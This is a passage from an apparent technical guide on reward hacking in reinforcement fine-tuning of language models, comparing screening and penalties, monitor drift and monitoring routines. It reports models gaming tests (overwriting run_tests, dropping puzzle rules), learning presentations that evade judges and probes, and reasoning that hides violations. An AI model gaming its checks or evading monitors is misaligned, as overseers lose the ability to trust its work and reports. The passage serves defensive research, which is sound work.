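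Even a complete cost function measures safety only in the simulator. *REAP* (2026) describes a parking system that learned in a simulator built from scans of real places and then parked a real vehicle, including in very narrow mechanical slots. This is encouraging, but parking is slow and usually leaves time to brake. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) tracked the collision rates of several driving models during training as its developers adapted them for a real car. One model originally crashed in 85 to 95 percent of cases. The rate fell to between 31 and 48 percent after they changed its controls and its overhead view of the road, largely because it drove more cautiously and covered much less distance. Another model crashed slightly more often after the change of controls. A model that met a safety limit before such changes may therefore no longer meet it afterwards, so the team needs to measure the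 cost again on the system it will release.

### Hardening a starting model against later misuse

A company that releases a model may also want to limit what other people can train it to do. *TOKEN BUNCHER* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence against attackers who use reinforcement fine-tuning to remove a model's refusals. The method first trains the model to give nearly identical answers to a harmful request every time. The attacker's rollouts then earn nearly identical rewards, so the algorithm has little to reinforce. The method also adds noise to unlikely tokens, so that an attacker who forces the model toward them damages its abilities. Across three models and four training algorithms, the method reduced the harmfulness of the attacked models by 52 percent on average, compared with 10 percent or less for two earlier defences. It lowered performance on ordinary tasks by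 only 0.3 percent. For attackers who combine supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning, Feng and colleagues pair the method with another defence. The method offers little protection against accidental drift, because a medical or driving team trains on legitimate tasks, where the hardened model still varies its answers and learns from the reward as usual.

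## Removing or penalising bad rollouts during training

Some cheating will still occur despite clean tasks, a tested reward and a KL penalty, so a monitor checks individual rollouts for it. The monitor can be either a language model that reads the rollout's text or a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the model being trained. It runs after the grader scores each rollout and before the algorithm compares the scores within a group.

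The team can then drop the rollouts that the monitor flags (screening) or keep them in the group with a lower reward (a penalty).

### One group, three treatments

For example, a coding task might give a program 3.5 if it passes its tests and 0.5 if it runs but fails them. In a group of four rollouts, one solves the problem, one fails, and two cheat by replacing the tests with ones that always pass. The correct program and both cheats score 3.5. The table shows each rollout's advantage before GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

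| Rollout | No intervention | Cheats screened | Cheats' reward set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cheat | +0.75 | none | −1.0 |
| Second cheat | +0.75 | none | −1.0 |
| Correct program | +0.75 | +1.5 | +2.5 |
| Failed program | −2.25 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| *Group mean* | *2.75* | *2.0* | *1.0* |

With no intervention, the update reinforces each cheat as strongly as the correct program. Screening removes that reinforcement, but it makes the cheats less likely only indirectly, as the correct program takes a larger share of the probability. The penalty gives each cheat a negative advantage, so the update directly makes it less likely.

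This difference matters most on problems the model can't solve. Suppose the group has two cheats and two failures. Screening leaves only the two failures, which have the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the group. If the cheats instead stay in the group with a reward of 0, they get −0.25 and the failures get +0.25, which become −1 and +1 after the division.

To discourage cheating on these problems, the team also has to make the penalty large enough that a cheat scores lower than an honest failure. Deducting 3.0 from a cheat leaves it with 0.5, the same as a failure, so a group made up of cheats and failures again gives no training signal.

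Training also has to exclude screened-out rollouts from the group mean. Wong and colleagues leave them out of the advantage calculation and keep only the KL penalty on their tokens. If a team kept the cheating rollouts' rewards in the mean, the correct program in the example would get an advantage of +0.75 instead of +1.5. An honest answer with partial credit could even score below the mean, and the update would then discourage it.

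### The December 2025 benchmark

In December 2025, Wong and colleagues published a benchmark that compared the two methods. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on 992 medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. Each prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the program. If the model defined its own function with that name, that function replaced the real tests, though the prompt didn't say so. A rollout counted as cheating if its program passed the model's own tests but failed the real ones.

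Before training, the model cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09 percent of its answers. In every run without an intervention, the model found the loophole, usually within 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, the models cheated on about 79 percent of test problems. On another 14 percent, they solved the problem but also replaced the tests. Some of the new test functions were empty, some printed results without checking them, and some contained wrong tests that matched the model's wrong answers.

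Wong and colleagues first used perfect labels, taken from the real tests. A penalty of 3.0, which cancelled the reward for passing, kept cheating near zero. With screening, the cheating rate was 0.9 percent. Both methods also produced models that programmed better than those trained in the same environment without the loophole. This surprised the researchers, who haven't explained it.

Cheating developed even though the monitor removed every successful cheat, probably because it removed only those. A program that solved the problem and also replaced the tests was correct, so it stayed in training with its full reward. Since the advantage applies to the whole rollout, GRPO reinforced the replacement along with the solution. In the screening runs, attempts to replace the tests kept increasing. Once the model has this habit, an attempt becomes a successful cheat when the model can't solve the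 problem.

If the correct program in the four-rollout example had also replaced its tests, the advantages of the three rollouts that did so would sum to +2.25 with no intervention, +1.5 with screening and +0.5 when cheats earn 0. The penalty would offset most of the reinforcement in this group, but not all of it.

It is better to flag any replacement of the tests, whether or not the program is correct. This problem is harder to fix in medicine, because a monitor that removes answers agreeing with mistaken patients still leaves flattering answers to patients who happen to be right.

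### Results with imperfect monitors

Few projects have perfect labels, so Wong and colleagues also tested monitors that make mistakes. They simulated accuracies of 90 and 70 percent by randomly flipping some correct labels. At both levels, penalties reduced cheating more than screening did, but also harmed the model's programming performance more.

They then tried two realistic monitors. The first, a probe, was about 80 percent accurate during the penalty runs, and none of these runs learned to cheat. When they used the same probe for screening, one run in three learned to cheat. The second monitor, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, was accurate only about half the time during training. It caught 85 to 95 percent of cheats, so it must have flagged many honest answers. It still gave some protection when used for penalties, but two of the three screening runs learned to cheat. With either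 method, the models trained with Haiku became much worse at programming than those trained with the probe or perfect labels.

Each setup was run with three seeds, and the outcomes varied a lot. The penalty did worse with the simulated 90 percent monitor than with the less accurate probe, because one bad run raised the simulated monitor's average to 15 percent cheating. Wong and colleagues suggest that the probe may detect early signs of cheating, but the difference could also be due to chance. Across all five monitors, four screening runs ended with more than 20 percent cheating, compared with one penalty run. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about a third of the time with 15 runs of each.

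The evidence on task performance is somewhat better. At the same monitor accuracy, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more of the problems than models trained with a penalty (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). This makes sense because a penalty teaches the model to avoid good answers that the monitor wrongly flags, whereas screening only discards them.

In one of the failed runs, the probe screened out more than half of the rollouts. Correct answers were already rare, so the few cheats the probe missed made up most of the remaining high-scoring rollouts, and cheating became dominant within a few steps. Teams that use screening should therefore track the share of rollouts they drop.

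In the other run, the penalty was too small. The monitor caught 90 percent of cheats, which then earned 0.5, and missed the rest, which earned 3.5. The average reward for cheating was

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest failure earned 0.5, so cheating still had a higher average reward on problems the model couldn't solve. Wong and colleagues calculate that a penalty of 4.0 would have lowered the average reward for cheating to −0.10. In general, the penalty must exceed the reward for passing divided by the share of cheats caught. That threshold is 3.0 ÷ 0.9 = 3.33 here, and it would be 4.29 with a monitor that catches 70 percent. A larger penalty also does more damage whenever the monitor flags an honest answer.

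Later work doesn't settle which method is better. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a 2026 workshop paper, adds a medical conversation environment. It reports that the best interventions matched the performance of models trained without a loophole, with no significant increase in cheating. The team's November 2026 follow-up, which used ten seeds per setup, recommends screening when the monitor is a probe. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) also favours removal. In its experiments with agents in grid worlds and simulated robots, discarding harmful experience worked better than replacing its reward with a large penalty. Those agents learn quite differently from a language model trained with GRPO, so this is weak evidence for language models.

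### Cheats that the monitor can't see

The simulated monitors made random mistakes, but real ones tend to miss particular kinds of cheating. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with number puzzles. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and it also returned the program that checked its answer. The monitor caught the model cheating only when it replaced the check with one that always passed.

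When Ward and colleagues penalised that cheat, Qwen3-8B stopped using it, but in about 26 percent of rollouts it removed the rule that each number could be used only once. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. In the monitor's reports, the model would have appeared to have stopped cheating.

Screening doesn't solve this problem either. Ward and colleagues compared penalties and screening in six simpler environments with a much smaller model. In one, the model answered questions such as what colour a banana is, and earned extra reward for adding words such as "actually" or "indeed". The monitor flagged "actually" but not "indeed", and a model trained with penalties learned to say "indeed" every time. Averaged over the six environments, both methods nearly eliminated the cheats that the monitor could detect but left high rates of those it couldn't.

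### Cheating that comes back

Cheating can also decline without any intervention and then return. Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on LeetCode problems. The rewards were the same as in the December benchmark, and the models could again rewrite the tests. Both models went through the same three phases in all five seeds:

1. For about the first 10 steps, they often rewrote the tests. The new tests still checked the answers, though, and the models' own programs failed them.
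2. From about step 10 to step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems honestly, with little success.
3. From about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, now with ones that only printed results and so always passed. This soon dominated training.

Someone who checked the run at step 20 might have concluded that the problem had gone away.

Wu and Tang traced the rebound to too little reward for honest solutions. When they used easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never went back to cheating, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer, did. In another test, they limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update, and cheating returned sooner in both models as they lowered the limit from 50 to 10. A monitor that wrongly screens out many correct answers would probably have a similar effect.

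They also tried a penalty based on the models' activations. They collected pairs of sentences that were as similar as possible, except that one involved taking a shortcut. They averaged the difference in activations across the pairs to get a "shortcut" direction, and rollouts that cheated tended to score higher along it. None of the sentences were about programming, so the method needs no examples of the cheat.

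If a rollout's shortcut score was above the group's average, Wu and Tang reduced its reward before computing the advantages. They tried two formulas, in which z is the number of standard deviations above the average:

- subtraction: new reward = reward − 2z
- multiplication: new reward = reward × (1 − 2σ(z))

Here σ is the logistic function, which is 0.5 when z is zero and approaches 1 as z grows. The table shows how often the trained models cheated when they could rewrite the tests, and how many LeetCode problems they solved when they couldn't.

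| Method | Phi-4-mini cheated | Phi-4-mini solved | Llama-3.2-3B cheated | Llama-3.2-3B solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Subtraction | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Multiplication | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |

The size of the penalty probably explains much of the difference between the formulas. For example, if a cheat earns 3.5 and has a z of 1, subtraction reduces its reward to 1.5, which is still three times the reward for an honest failure. Multiplication reduces it to −1.6, which is less than an honest failure earns.

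The better formula still left a lot of cheating. Wu and Tang say they read the score at the last token of the prompt, but the activations there are the same for every rollout in a group, so z would always be zero. They may have meant the last token of the rollout, which anyone reproducing the method would need to check.

### Filtering saved rollouts and training on the rest

Some teams filter rollouts outside the reinforcement loop. They save a large batch, delete the bad rollouts and train on the rest with supervised fine-tuning, often to prepare a model for RFT. The batch doesn't change, so the team can check it thoroughly once, and the model can't adapt to the monitor in the meantime. But supervised fine-tuning doesn't use negative advantages, so it makes everything in the remaining rollouts more likely, including any bad habits that the filter missed.

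The usual filter keeps every rollout that passes its tests, including successful cheats. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much damage keeping those cheats can do, using the number puzzles that Ward and colleagues later adopted. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions, of which 15,599 passed. About 1.2 percent of those, or fewer than 200, were cheats.

After supervised fine-tuning on this set, the models almost never cheated, so a quick test would have found nothing wrong. During RFT, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B learned to exploit the loophole within 100 steps and ended up cheating more than 96 percent of the time. Neither learned to cheat when Khalifa and colleagues ran RFT without the supervised stage. Some models were more resistant, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated at all.

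Removing every cheat from the set before RFT kept Qwen2.5-7B's cheating near zero throughout training, and the model solved about 78 percent of the puzzles, the best result of any method tested. Penalising cheats during RFT also worked fairly well. Lowering the reward for a cheat from 1 to between 0.75 and 0.25 kept cheating below 20 percent, and larger penalties worked better. Even with the largest penalty, a cheat still earned more than a failure (0.25 versus 0). The penalties were probably enough because the model could solve most of the puzzles without cheating.

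A filter that catches only some of the cheating helps much less than one that catches it all. Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on saved coding sessions, half of which contained cheating, and assumed a monitor that identified one cheat in five. Removing those left cheating in 44 percent of the remaining sessions. With a perfect filter, the trained model cheated on fewer than about 5 percent of test tasks, but with the weaker filter it cheated more often. Perfect filtering avoided teaching the model to cheat, but did not make it less likely to cheat when instructed to. With such instructions, it cheated on roughly 30 percent of tasks, about the same as before training. Ward and colleagues trained only one model per method, so small differences mean little.

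### When perfect filtering backfires

Even after every rollout that cheats is removed, training on the rest can make a model cheat more if they were generated with a prompt that encouraged cheating. Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with a few test cases, one of which was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by including a special case for the wrong one. A system prompt told the model to do this if necessary, and it did so 28 percent of the time.

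The researchers sampled ten answers to each problem and selected honest ones. An automated judge removed any that still cheated, and the team read through the remaining answers. They then removed the encouragement from the prompt and trained the model on these answers.

The trained model cheated significantly more often on new problems of the same type than it had before training, and nearly as much as a model trained in the ordinary way only on cheating answers. Cheating fell when the team trained on honest answers without changing the prompt.

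The reasoning that came before the honest answers seems to explain this. In half of the reasoning texts the model mentioned the test cases, in 32 percent it said it intended to pass them, and in 20 percent it noted that one was wrong. In one, it considered a workaround for the wrong test before deciding to write the correct program first. Such thoughts are a response to an instruction in the original prompt. Training without that prompt teaches the model to have them unprompted, and on other problems they lead to cheating.

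The effect also appeared when Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's answers, though it was strongest in GPT-4o-mini. This suggests the reasoning caused part of the effect, but the answers may also have carried subtler patterns that only the same model picks up. The study used supervised fine-tuning on 146 examples and covered one coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. The researchers don't think this mechanism explains why leading models cheat today.

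One reader of the post suggested that the filter mostly kept problems that were hard to cheat on, where a model can do little more than talk about cheating. Azarbal replied that with ten attempts per problem, even problems with high cheating rates often yielded at least one honest answer. The same reader proposed also removing answers whose reasoning mentioned the tests. Azarbal predicted that halving those mentions would shrink the effect by 40 percent in GPT-4o-mini and 70 percent in the other models.

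Azarbal later reversed the procedure to reduce misbehaviour. The model answers under a prompt that discourages bad behaviour and is then trained on those answers paired with a more permissive prompt.

Khalifa and colleagues' perfect filter worked well, but their prompt did not encourage cheating. A team that filters saved rollouts should therefore check the answers, the prompt that produced them, and some of the reasoning. In a medical project, for example, it would be risky to ask a model for overconfident diagnoses, keep only the correct ones, and train on them under a neutral prompt.

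### Choosing what to do with a flagged rollout

Most of the evidence comes from small models that cheat on programming tasks, so a team should test these starting points in a short trial with several seeds.

| Action | When it fits | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | The monitor often flags good answers, or it is a probe; the model often succeeds honestly | The share of rollouts dropped; attempts that the monitor doesn't count as cheating |
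| Penalise | A reliable check can identify the behaviour, such as a comparison showing that a test file has changed | Whether cheating still pays more on average than honest failure |
| Stop and repair | The team knows the loophole; honest successes are rare; the monitor flags most rollouts or misses a whole type of cheat | New exploits after the repair |

Customers of hosted services, who usually can't screen, can still apply a penalty by building the monitor into the grader.

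If a behaviour could kill someone, such as recommending a fatal dose, screening alone is a poor choice because it never directly discourages that behaviour. A penalty is better if the check is accurate. If the check often flags safe doses, the penalty may teach the model to avoid giving doses at all, so the team should improve the check before using a penalty.

Once developers know how a model cheats, repairing the task is usually better than removing or penalising bad rollouts. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), a report on training AI agents, describes another coding agent that found official fixes through Git history. A monitor would have to recognise every command that can reveal a fix, whereas removing that part of the history prevents this kind of cheating altogether. If the problem is that the model rarely succeeds honestly, the solution is to add easier tasks.

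After a repair, the team should go back to a copy of the model saved before the cheating began. Training the current copy further may lower the cheating rate without removing the tendency to cheat. Khalifa and colleagues' models almost never cheated when RFT began, but some cheated on nearly every puzzle by the end.

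## Keeping the monitor reliable while the model trains against it

Teams usually test a monitor on saved rollouts before training starts. The result can be out of date within a hundred steps because the model's answers change, and the monitor soon has to judge text unlike anything in the test. Training also favours cheats that the monitor misses, because they keep their full reward.

Suppose 90 of every 100 cheats in the test are a type the monitor always catches, and the other 10 are a type it never catches. The monitor scores 90 percent. If a penalty then eliminates the first type, the monitor catches none of the remaining cheats, although it hasn't changed.

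A further weakness of probes is that an update to the model can change the activations they read, so the same text gets a lower score than before.

### How simple monitors failed

The main evidence comes from the November 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-4B in the coding, medical chat and biography environments with ten seeds per setup. They ran most of their experiments on coding. They counted a coding run as cheating if answers that used the loophole outnumbered correct ones, or if the share of correct answers fell below half its starting level.

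They tested two kinds of monitor. They trained the probe on examples of deception in unrelated tasks, since a real team often won't know the loophole in advance. The language-model judge was Qwen3-235B, with instructions that described cheating in general but not this particular cheat. On held-out coding answers, the probe was 76 percent accurate and the judge 86 percent.

In the simplest setup, each flag subtracted 3.0 from the model's reward, as much as passing the tests added. The model still learned to cheat in most runs, whether the monitor was a judge or a probe. Models trained with the judge ended up only slightly better at programming than the starting model, and those trained with the probe ended up slightly worse.

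Simulated monitors with random errors did as well as the real monitors or better, even one with 70 percent accuracy, lower than either real monitor had at the start. Random errors have no pattern for the model to learn, so every cheat carries the same risk of a penalty throughout the run. The real monitors made their mistakes on particular kinds of answer, and training moved the model toward those answers.

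The judge's mistakes were related to how the model presented its cheats. Of the 70 text features the team tested, 37 correlated with whether the judge recognised a cheat. Each correlation was small, but one of the features appeared in 29 percent of cheats in runs with the judge, compared with 5 percent in runs without a monitor. The model's new habits also reduced the accuracy of judges not used in its training. In three of the runs, accuracy fell by 43 percent for the training judge and by 30 to 34 percent for three judges from other companies.

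The probe failed in two stages. The models first learned to cheat in ways the probe had misjudged from the beginning. Their activations shifted only after cheating had become common. Wong and colleagues measured the shift by scoring the same text twice, once with the trained model's activations and once with the starting model's. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score from the trained model's activations was 0.24 lower on average.

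The shift can also happen in a run that looks successful from its outputs and flags. In one run with a very sensitive probe, the model never took up cheating. Early on, the probe wrongly flagged about 60 percent of the model's answers, but by step 400 it flagged almost none. By then it also caught only 48 percent of a saved set of cheats, down from 89 percent, so it would have missed about half of any similar cheating that started later.

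One remedy is to run the probe on a frozen copy of the starting model, whose activations for a given text can't change. Prasad, Watts and colleagues did this in *Features as Rewards* (2026) while training a 12-billion-parameter model to correct its own factual errors. After 360 steps, the reward probes worked equally well on the frozen copy and the trained model, though the team checked this with only one seed. Running a frozen copy takes extra compute, and it doesn't stop the model from learning to write text that the probe misjudges.

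### When cheating pays despite the monitor

Wong and colleagues explain the results of the simulated monitors by comparing average rewards. In the coding environment, a program earns 0.5 for running and another 3.0 for passing. When cheating took off, the models were solving about 35 percent of the problems. With a monitor that is right 90 percent of the time and a penalty of 3.0, cheating earns 0.8 on average, as it did in the December benchmark. Trying to solve the problem earns

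0.5 + 0.35 × 3.0 − 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.25

Honest attempts therefore earn more reward. The paper describes the last deduction as a penalty on correct attempts, but the total of 1.25 is correct only if the monitor wrongly flags 10 percent of all honest attempts, including failed ones.

The same comparison gives a rule for any monitor. Let r be the share of cheats it catches, f the share of honest attempts it flags, p the share of problems the model solves and W the penalty. Honest attempts pay better when

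W × (r − f) > 3.0 × (1 − p)

The table applies this to the monitors in the study, using their error rates before training and a solve rate of 35 percent.

| Monitor | Cheats caught | Honest answers flagged | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 2.4 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 4.9 |
| Judge | 67% | 4% | 3.1 |
| Probe, standard threshold | 51% | 10% | 4.7 |
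| Probe, lower threshold | 88% | 40% | 4.0 |

By this estimate, a penalty of 3.0 was large enough only for the first monitor. It was almost enough for the judge at the start, but the required penalty rose as the judge missed more cheats. If a monitor flags honest answers as often as cheats, no penalty is large enough.

The rule uses averages over all problems, while GRPO compares answers to the same problem. On a problem that the model never solves, an honest attempt earns 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 under the 90 percent monitor, and cheating earns 0.8. Cheating can therefore spread from the hardest problems even when it doesn't earn more reward on average.

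### Larger and more frequent penalties

Wong and colleagues tried raising the penalty and making the monitor more sensitive. They also compared a fixed penalty with one proportional to the monitor's score. For each setup, they measured the ratio of the average penalty to the rest of the reward in the first 20 steps.

Small or rare penalties didn't stop the cheating at all. Cheating still brought enough reward, even with an occasional deduction, that evading the monitor was unnecessary. Setups in which the penalty made up more of the reward had less cheating (correlation −0.65). Among setups that used probes, those with a larger penalty share also had somewhat larger shifts in the activations.

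At the extreme, with a proportional penalty of up to 6.0, the model learned mainly from the penalty, and 40 percent of the runs collapsed into useless answers, such as a program that returned its input unchanged. The probe gave nearly every answer some penalty, but an empty or meaningless answer got a smaller one than a serious attempt that failed, so GRPO reinforced the useless answers.

Screening avoided the shift in activations, although models could still learn cheats that the probe didn't recognise. It brought no benefit with judges.

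### Better monitors

Wong and colleagues' comparison of four judges shows that testing a judge before training can reveal little about how well it will work during training. Before training, Qwen3-235B and GLM 5.1 had accuracies of 86 and 85 percent, and each caught 67 percent of cheats. But models trained with GLM 5.1, the more capable judge overall, solved 19.4 percent of the test problems, while those trained with Qwen3-235B solved 12.7 percent. Judges that scored higher on general benchmarks tended to lose less accuracy during training, though four judges are too few to establish this firmly. Reasoning before answering helped Qwen3-235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

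A probe trained on cheats from the same task did much better than the general one. The team let three runs learn to cheat, trained a probe on their answers, and used it as a penalty in ten new runs. It suppressed cheating in all ten. In the three runs that repeated the original seeds, the activations didn't shift. In the seven with new seeds, they shifted by 0.32, more than with the general probe, so the probe may have been losing its ability to detect cheating in those runs. Some of the problems used to train the probe also appeared in the new runs, which probably made it look better than it would on fresh tasks.

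This method suits a team that can do a few unmonitored trial runs and already has a way to label the cheats. It offers less protection against a cheat that didn't appear in those trials.

### Easier tasks

Easier training problems also reduced cheating, with or without a monitor. On the standard problems, which the starting model solved about 20 percent of the time, the model learned to cheat in all ten unmonitored runs. On an easier set, which the starting model solved 49 percent of the time, the model learned to cheat in six of ten runs, and cheating began to rise sharply about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of the runs on the easier set made almost no difference, so the easier problems had not simply delayed the cheating.

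The expected-value rule may explain why this works. With a monitor that is 90 percent accurate, the penalty needed to deter cheating falls from 3.0 to 1.9 as the solve rate rises from 20 to 49 percent. Correct answers also raise a group's average reward, which reduces the advantage of a cheat.

However, reward hacking can also emerge sooner when tasks are too easy. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes experiments where a 1-billion-parameter model wrote short texts under rules such as "use no commas" and earned a hidden extra reward for using the word "silver". The word appeared in half of the answers after 38 steps when the rules were almost impossible to satisfy, after 47 to 51 steps when the model satisfied them from the start, and after 58 to 77 steps when it could gradually learn to follow them.

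This result probably differs from the coding results because adding "silver" raises the reward even for an answer that follows every rule, whereas a program that already passes its tests gains nothing by replacing them. Easier questions may also not help if, for example, a medical grader gives extra credit for reassuring language, because the model can still earn that credit by adding reassurance to a correct diagnosis.

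The order of the tasks also affects how early cheating starts. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 runs on LeetCode problems, most with the same loophole that Wong and colleagues used. Cheating started earlier when problems went from easy to hard than it did with many other orders, probably because the hard problems were then grouped at the end, where few correct answers compete with the cheats. Wong and colleagues recommend either easier problems or a curriculum, which usually means this order. Mixing in easy problems throughout the run seems safer.

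Deng and colleagues also built a simulator that learns from a few small runs how cheating spreads between tasks. It used ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model to predict when cheating would dominate in a 4-billion-parameter model, with a median error of 11 percent. Four task orders chosen with its help delayed that point by 97 percent on average. The simulator needs runs in which someone has already labelled the cheating, so it can't warn of an unknown loophole.

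### Results in medical chat and biographies

Wong and colleagues then combined several of these changes in the other two environments. They made the monitors more sensitive, replaced some hard tasks with easier ones, used a stronger judge, and used probes for screening rather than for penalties.

In medical chat, the original probe didn't reduce the rate of agreement with mistaken patients. The improved probe setup cut that rate by 22.4 percentage points, to about the level of models trained without the patients' suggestions, but accuracy fell by 1.2 points. The original judge helped somewhat. The improved judge cut the rate by 23.2 points with no loss of accuracy.

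The probe achieved this with a threshold that also flagged many answers that weren't flattering. On held-out answers, it caught 75 percent of the flattering ones but flagged 48 percent of the others. The original threshold caught only 18 percent of the flattering answers. False alarms do less harm in screening than in a penalty, but a team would need to check which answers screening removes. If the probe mostly flagged answers that correctly agreed with a worried patient, for instance, the model would get little practice at confirming a real emergency.

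In the biography environment, the improved judge helped but the probe barely did. The table shows average scores for detail and correctness, where correctness is the share of claims that Wikipedia supported.

| Training | Detail | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Without the loophole | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| No monitor | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| Original probe | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| Improved probe | 0.88 | 0.11 |
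| Original judge | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| Improved judge | 0.40 | 0.32 |

The improved probe cut the rate of cheating by only 9 percentage points, and the biographies were as inaccurate as those written without a monitor. The probe had caught 68 percent of invented biographies in testing, but only about 30 percent of those that appeared as cheating rose sharply. Easier tasks and screening made the probe's results slightly worse here.

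The improved judge cut cheating by 86.2 points, which eliminated it under the study's definition. The study counts a biography as cheating only if its correctness is below 0.20 and its detail is above 0.70, so a biography doesn't count if two-thirds of its claims are false. Correctness was still well below the 0.49 that models reached without the loophole.

An earlier conference abstract by Wong and colleagues reported that better designs reduced cheating from 70–100 percent to zero. The November paper claims only that some of these designs returned cheating to its pre-training level. It also states that no method fully prevented cheating without some loss of performance, although the medical judge came close.

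### Larger models and written reasoning

All these results come from a model with 4 billion parameters that answered without writing out its reasoning. Wong and colleagues warn that larger models may behave in more sophisticated ways and that probes for them may be harder to train. However, larger models usually write out their reasoning, which gives a monitor more to read.

A model's reasoning can reveal surprisingly little about its behaviour. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three models with 20 to 120 billion parameters on rewards that contradicted the instructions. One reward, for example, went to answers that exceeded the stated word limit. The trained models followed the rewards rather than the instructions in 87 percent of their answers. The stronger of the two monitors tested, which read only the task and the reasoning,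 flagged 18 percent of these cases, although the models had never trained against a monitor. In the word-limit task, the reasoning was mostly about staying within the limit, while the answers could be three times too long.

The monitor in this study didn't see the final answers, and a simple word count would have caught every violation in that task. The study is therefore evidence against monitoring the reasoning alone, but not against monitoring large models in general.

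Yan and Hewitt also made the reasoning more informative. They showed another language model a sample of high- and low-scoring answers and had it describe what the reward seemed to favour. They then trained the original model again, with this description in half of the prompts. The share of cheats flagged rose to 85 percent, but in one task the monitor also began to flag models trained on the correct reward. The description may be more useful than the retraining, because a developer can learn from it what to fix. In a task where the model compared two answers, the reward favoured answers by Gemini regardless of quality, according to the description.

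Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) suggests that the most capable models have similar problems. In February 2026, the company discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. Among other things, the model had learned to add excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic was also creating training environments faster than its systems could check them, and human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the monitors' warnings as false alarms. It has since added a monitor to its riskier environments, modified to avoid encouraging the model to evade it, but hasn't published how the modification works or how effective it is.

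The general mechanism probably carries over to larger models, since it depends on how reinforcement works and not on model size. The specific error rates, penalties and thresholds probably won't carry over, so each team has to measure its own.

### A monitoring routine

The first task is to label fresh rollouts throughout the run, including some that the monitor didn't flag. Counting flags alone can be misleading, as in this invented example with 256 rollouts per step:

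| | Step 100 | Step 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts flagged | 40 | 20 |
| Real cheats among them | 24 | 10 |
| Unflagged rollouts read, out of the total | 54 of 216 | 59 of 236 |
| Cheats found among those read | 3 | 10 |
| Estimated cheats missed | 12 | 40 |
| Estimated share of cheats caught | 67% | 20% |

The estimated number of cheats rose from 36 to 50 even though the number of flags halved. Such estimates are rough, since finding 3 cheats among 54 answers is compatible with about 3 to 33 missed cheats in the whole batch. Pooling the samples from several neighbouring steps helps. Reviewers should also read extra unflagged answers with high rewards, because those influence the model most, but should leave them out of this estimate.

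Reviewers need more than the transcript to assign the labels. In *BenchShield* (2026), a study of cheating in tests of AI agents, a language model used the task, the transcript and the reported result to judge whether agents had cheated in 40 recorded sessions. It missed 65 percent of the cheats and wrongly flagged 62.5 percent of the honest sessions. Reviewers should also have the grader's code, a record of what it scored, and the environment's settings. For medical answers, they need the reference diagnosis and a clinician's judgement. Given Anthropic's experience, reviewers who dismiss a flag should have to record their reasons.

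The team should keep a second monitor out of training and compare its verdicts with the first one's. The two monitors should differ in type as well as developer, because evasion learned against one judge partly carried over to three others. If the monitor is a probe, the team can also run it on the starting model's activations for the same answers and track the difference between the two scores. An auditing agent can look for changes that nobody has defined in advance. The agent in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compares answers from early and late in training, forms a theory of what the model is exploiting, and narrows down when the exploitation began. Gupta and Joshi report that it detected all six runs in which the model cheated.

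Trial runs should use several seeds. If a setup leads to cheating in one run out of five, three trials will all look clean about half the time, and ten trials will all look clean about 11 percent of the time. At 95 percent confidence, ten clean trials are still consistent with a true rate of up to about 26 percent. The timing of cheating also varies between runs. When Deng and colleagues used five runs to estimate when cheating would dominate in five others with the same settings, the estimate was off by 24 percent on average. The final run should therefore be monitored even if every trial was clean.

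The team should write its stopping rule before training begins, when it has no invested computing time to protect. Reasonable grounds for stopping include:

- the estimated share of cheats exceeds a set limit
- flags become rarer while reviewers find more missed cheats
- the two monitors disagree more and more often
- the probe's scores on the trained and starting models move apart
- the share of correct answers falls below half its starting level

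Deng and colleagues define the onset of cheating as the point where half of the rollouts cheat, which is far too late for a medical or driving system. A limit of 2 percent would be more sensible, but being 95 percent confident that the rate is below it takes about 150 answers with no cheating. Checks also have to be frequent. In Prime Intellect's experiments, the rewarded word went from almost absent to half of the answers in roughly 20 steps, so a check every 50 steps could miss the whole rise. Checking 150 answers every 10 steps means reading 6,000 answers over a 400-step run. A strong model with access to the grader's records could label most of them, and clinicians could read a random share and every case where the monitors disagree.

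When the rule takes effect, the team repairs the environment and returns to an earlier copy of the model, as Anthropic did. This works only if the team has saved copies often enough and kept each one until reviewers have checked the training steps after it.

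## Containing the harm from cheating that goes undetected

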